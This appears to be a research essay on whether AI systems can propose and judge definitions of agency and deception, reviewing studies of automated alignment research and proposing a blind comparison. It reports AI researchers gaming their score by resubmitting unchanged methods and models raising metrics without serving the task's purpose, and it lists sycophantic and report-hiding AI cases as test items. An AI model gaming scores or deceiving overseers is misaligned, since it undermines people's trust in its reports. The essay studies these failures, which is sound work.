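*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, a forum post from October 2026, gives some idea of what to expect from AI-assisted definitions. It treats one person as several players, including future selves, and defines new kinds of equilibrium for the games these selves play with one another. In the standard test for such games, a plan is stable if no player can gain by departing from it for one move and then returning to it. The post varies this test, and its author had "substantial AI assistance" with the mathematics. The new concepts describe exactly a familiar problem, how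 people work against themselves, but they don't define agency, deception or goals. Authors do not always disclose this kind of help, so readers can't be sure how much of a recent definition came from a model.

### The human record as a baseline

The group's three definitions have led to further theory and to measurements on small games and grids, but there is no sign that a developer has used any of them in a safety decision. If a model proposed a definition today and no developer had used it by 2028, it would have done no worse than these human definitions.

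Definitions that AI systems propose face a higher standard of scrutiny. Critics have found many specific cases in which a human definition gives a strange result, and anyone can test a new definition on the same cases.

The record doesn't show which definitions are correct, however. Informed people still disagree about whether deception requires intention and whether a trained model is an agent apart from its training process. If Carnap was right, different definitions may be best for different uses, so anyone who wants to rank them has to specify a use first.

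### What a proof checker settles

Computers can already do part of the judging. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about where the zeta function equals zero. The announced proof was made with Anthropic's model Claude and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Once Lean accepts a proof, people can know that the statement is true without following the argument themselves.

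People still have to read the statement. Someone writing the Riemann hypothesis in Lean might mistakenly restrict it to zeros with a real part greater than 1. There are no such zeros, so the restricted statement is trivially true, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. Mathematicians can easily rule out this kind of mistake because they have long agreed on what the hypothesis means. In the debates about agency and deception, people disagree about which statement to write down.

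A checker would have rejected the faulty proof that MEG is never negative, but no checker can determine whether a thermostat should count as an agent. Several other objections to the human definitions were also mathematical, and a model could test its own definition for the same faults before any person read it:

- Does every system meet the definition, just as every system maximises some utility function in Shah's construction?
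- Does the result change when somebody adds a constant to all the utilities, as Shimi's explainability score did?
- Do the claimed upper and lower limits hold?
- What result does the definition give in a fully specified case, such as the war game?

These tests would remove many bad definitions with little effort, but a definition can pass all of them and still be useless. A checker could also confirm Kenton and colleagues' theorem that their algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions, but that would not show that any real system meets those assumptions.

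People may mistake success on the checkable part for success on the whole. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. A commenter on the forum version compares this to aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when engineers had formally verified parts of the automation, yet aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required. According to the commenter, it took outside researchers who studied pilots to ask whether meeting the specification was the right test of safety. A definition of deception with flawless proofs could fail in the same way if it left out the kind of deception that causes harm.

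### Judging research proposals

The best evidence on whether models can do the rest of the judging comes from *TASTE*, in which Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a different skill, telling good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. They chose proposals because nobody can check the value of much safety research automatically. One of their examples is research on detecting deception, which depends on correctly attributing beliefs and intentions to models.

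Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, each in response to a question about a research problem. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The experts' first preferences matched those of other experts only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for preferences that an expert held with strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least 2 points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that another expert would agree with the recorded preference on 77 per cent of the 92 remaining pairs.

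The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60 per cent of pairs, and no other model did clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz reports a similar weakness in everyday use of GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model that solves extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what its user wants.

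Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points. When the researchers showed models examples of earlier preferences, the models often looked for techniques particular experts liked instead of learning to judge better.

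One reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. The experts had 150 minutes for every 15 proposals, including discussion, or about ten minutes each. Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web. The objection matters even more for definitions, since few people could understand terminal arrows in ten minutes, let alone find the flaw in a theorem about them.

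### Research with a score to improve

AI systems do much better when an experiment can settle who is right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task. The margin of error was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but excluded parity.

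The closest example in alignment is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which covers ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including sycophancy, jailbreaks and deception. For each failure, five copies of an AI researcher built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

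A method's score was the geometric mean, over three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another would score √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30 per cent, where an ordinary average would give 50. The geometric mean therefore favours methods that work on every benchmark. The best methods closed between 26 per cent of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96 per cent, for reward hacking, with 82 per cent for deception. These methods also reduced all ten failures on benchmarks that the AI researchers had never seen.

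The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which human researchers had submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the AI researchers because the 28 people had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas. The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Even so, the result is strong evidence that AI systems can do useful alignment research when somebody has already decided what to measure.

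For deception, the AI systems started from a definition that somebody had already chosen. Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe the failure as a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false, and give MASK as an example of a benchmark for it. That description includes belief but leaves out the intention to mislead, a choice that people who study deception still dispute. The AI systems did not have to decide whether a model that plays a secret agent and reassures an invented President is deceiving anyone. Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI systems search for methods, and people refine the results.

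AI systems can also exploit a score. In 39 of 1,601 attempts, the AI systems acting as researchers cheated, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that models often raise a metric without fulfilling the purpose of the task. It also reports that researchers who read the long logs of such projects often misunderstand what happened.

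### Why definitions are closer to proposals

A model that proposes a definition of deception gets no score after half an hour, so someone has to judge the definition by weighing its closeness to ordinary usage against its usefulness. Shah disagreed with the 2021 review about how to weigh the two. In TASTE, 21 per cent of the disagreements between experts came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently, and another 23 per cent from different expectations about how techniques or future models would behave. People who disagree about definitions tend to do so for both reasons. For example, someone who expects future systems to plan their deception will want a definition that separates planning from habit.

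Using many AI judges may not help. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI systems doing automated research make correlated errors because they share weights and training data, and that human researchers share biases too. If each of three judges has a 20 per cent chance of missing a flaw in a definition and their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. If they are copies of one model that make the same mistakes, the figure is close to 20 per cent. The risk of missing a flaw is greatest when the judges are copies of the model that wrote the definition.

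Part of the problem can still be measured. If a definition of goal-directedness is meant to predict what systems will do in new conditions, researchers can test how well it does so. They could score ten models with each of two definitions, place the models in unfamiliar surroundings, and see which definition's scores better predicted whether each model kept pursuing the goal. AI systems could run hundreds of such tests on a proposed definition. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith recommends a similar use of automated researchers, to test and improve the methods people use to evaluate alignment research.

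But Wentworth's warning about proxies applies here too. A model could tune a definition until it predicted those ten systems well, without making it a better account of goals. A test of prediction also can't settle whether a company can truthfully tell the public that its system doesn't deceive people, because that depends on what the public means by "deceive".

### A blind comparison

Researchers could compare human and machine definitions directly. They would do better to commission new definitions than to use the published human ones, which most qualified judges would recognise. For example, they could commission ten from people and ten from AI systems for a stated use, such as deciding whether to investigate a model for strategic deception. Both groups should have the same time, the same proof checker and the same chance to revise, which the people in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study did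 not have. An editor would then put all 20 definitions into the same notation and remove anything that reveals who wrote them.

The published objections supply the test cases. These eight would be a start, and each definition would face the ones that concern its own concept:

| Case | Concept | Question for the experts |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that only twitches | Goal-directedness | Is twitching its goal? |
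| A program that plays tic-tac-toe from a table of moves | Goal-directedness | Is it trying to win? |
| A rock that happens to fit a bottle | Goal-directedness | Is it aiming to seal the bottle? |
| A thermostat | Agency | Is it an agent apart from its designers? |
| A language model with fixed weights that presses the other button when told of swapped wires | Agency | Is it an agent apart from its training? |
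| A seller who checks a heater carefully, wrongly thinks it safe, and would have recommended it anyway | Deception | Does the seller deceive the buyer? |
| An AI system that hides a report it has not read | Deception | Does it deceive the commander? |
| A chatbot that tells AMD's fans what they like to hear, out of habit | Deception | Does it deceive them? |

Experts would record their answers, and how confident they are, before they see any of the definitions. Otherwise they might change an answer to fit an elegant formula. TASTE suggests they should also discuss the cases in pairs and revise their answers, since individual experts' first answers may agree little better than chance.

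Some cases will still divide the experts, and these should not count for or against a definition. For the other cases, each expert should also say whether a good enough definition could overrule their answer, as biologists overruled the common view that whales are fish. A definition would then be marked down most for contradicting answers that the experts said no definition could overrule.

To address Carey's objection about the choice of variables, the organisers should also supply at least two reasonable models of each case, one more detailed than the other. The judges should know if a definition makes the thermostat an agent in one model but not in the other, and its author should not be allowed to pick the more convenient model afterwards.

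A small set of cases can't rank individual definitions. If a definition matches the experts 80 per cent of the time on average, its score on 12 cases will typically vary by one or two from chance alone, so scores of 9 and 10 are practically the same. The comparison would be more likely to show a difference between the ten human definitions and the ten machine definitions as groups, or that one group fails on a particular kind of case.

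Finally, the comparison would measure later use. The organisers could publish all the definitions under the project's name, keep the authorship secret for two years, and then record the highest level of adoption that each definition had reached. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure research judgement in models, uses a simpler signal, the rate at which a paper gains citations. This needs no experts, but it would rank a definition with 40 passing mentions above one that a single laboratory had run on a real system, while the levels of adoption would rank the second definition higher.

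### What would bias the result

The models' training data probably includes the objections, since Shah's essays and the comments on *Discovering Agents* have been public for years. A model's definition could therefore avoid the twitching robot problem because the model was trained on that case. This is fine when judging the definition itself, because human authors should learn from old objections too. To test whether a model could have found the problem without help, the organisers could write new cases and keep them private, as Sherburn does with the tasks in *TasteVal*.

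It is hard to check what a model has memorised. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a forum post, included a figure implying that Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised a paper from December 2025, but a reader pointed out that the model had come out in October 2025.

The old cases are also unfair to human authors because critics designed them to break particular human definitions, and nobody has yet looked for cases that would break an AI system's. A new definition might pass all eight cases and fail on a ninth that a critic would have found in an afternoon. The organisers should therefore give critics a fixed amount of time to attack each entry, without telling them who wrote it.

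Human definitions would have an advantage if definitions were judged by later use, because researchers build on their own work, as Everitt did with the definition of an agent, and a model has no colleagues or students to build on its work. Counting only use by people unconnected to the authors would reduce this advantage, although well-known researchers would still attract more readers once their names were public. The bias could also favour AI definitions if AI systems write many of the later papers and tend to prefer definitions that resemble their own.

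Two years may also be too short to measure use. The definition of an agent has been public since 2022, MEG since 2024 and the ratio of performance to ability since 2025, so the organisers would have to compare definitions at the same time after publication. Even then, they could miss definitions that are taken up slowly, such as Orseau and colleagues' test for distinguishing agents from devices. MacDermott and colleagues built on its central technique six years after it appeared.
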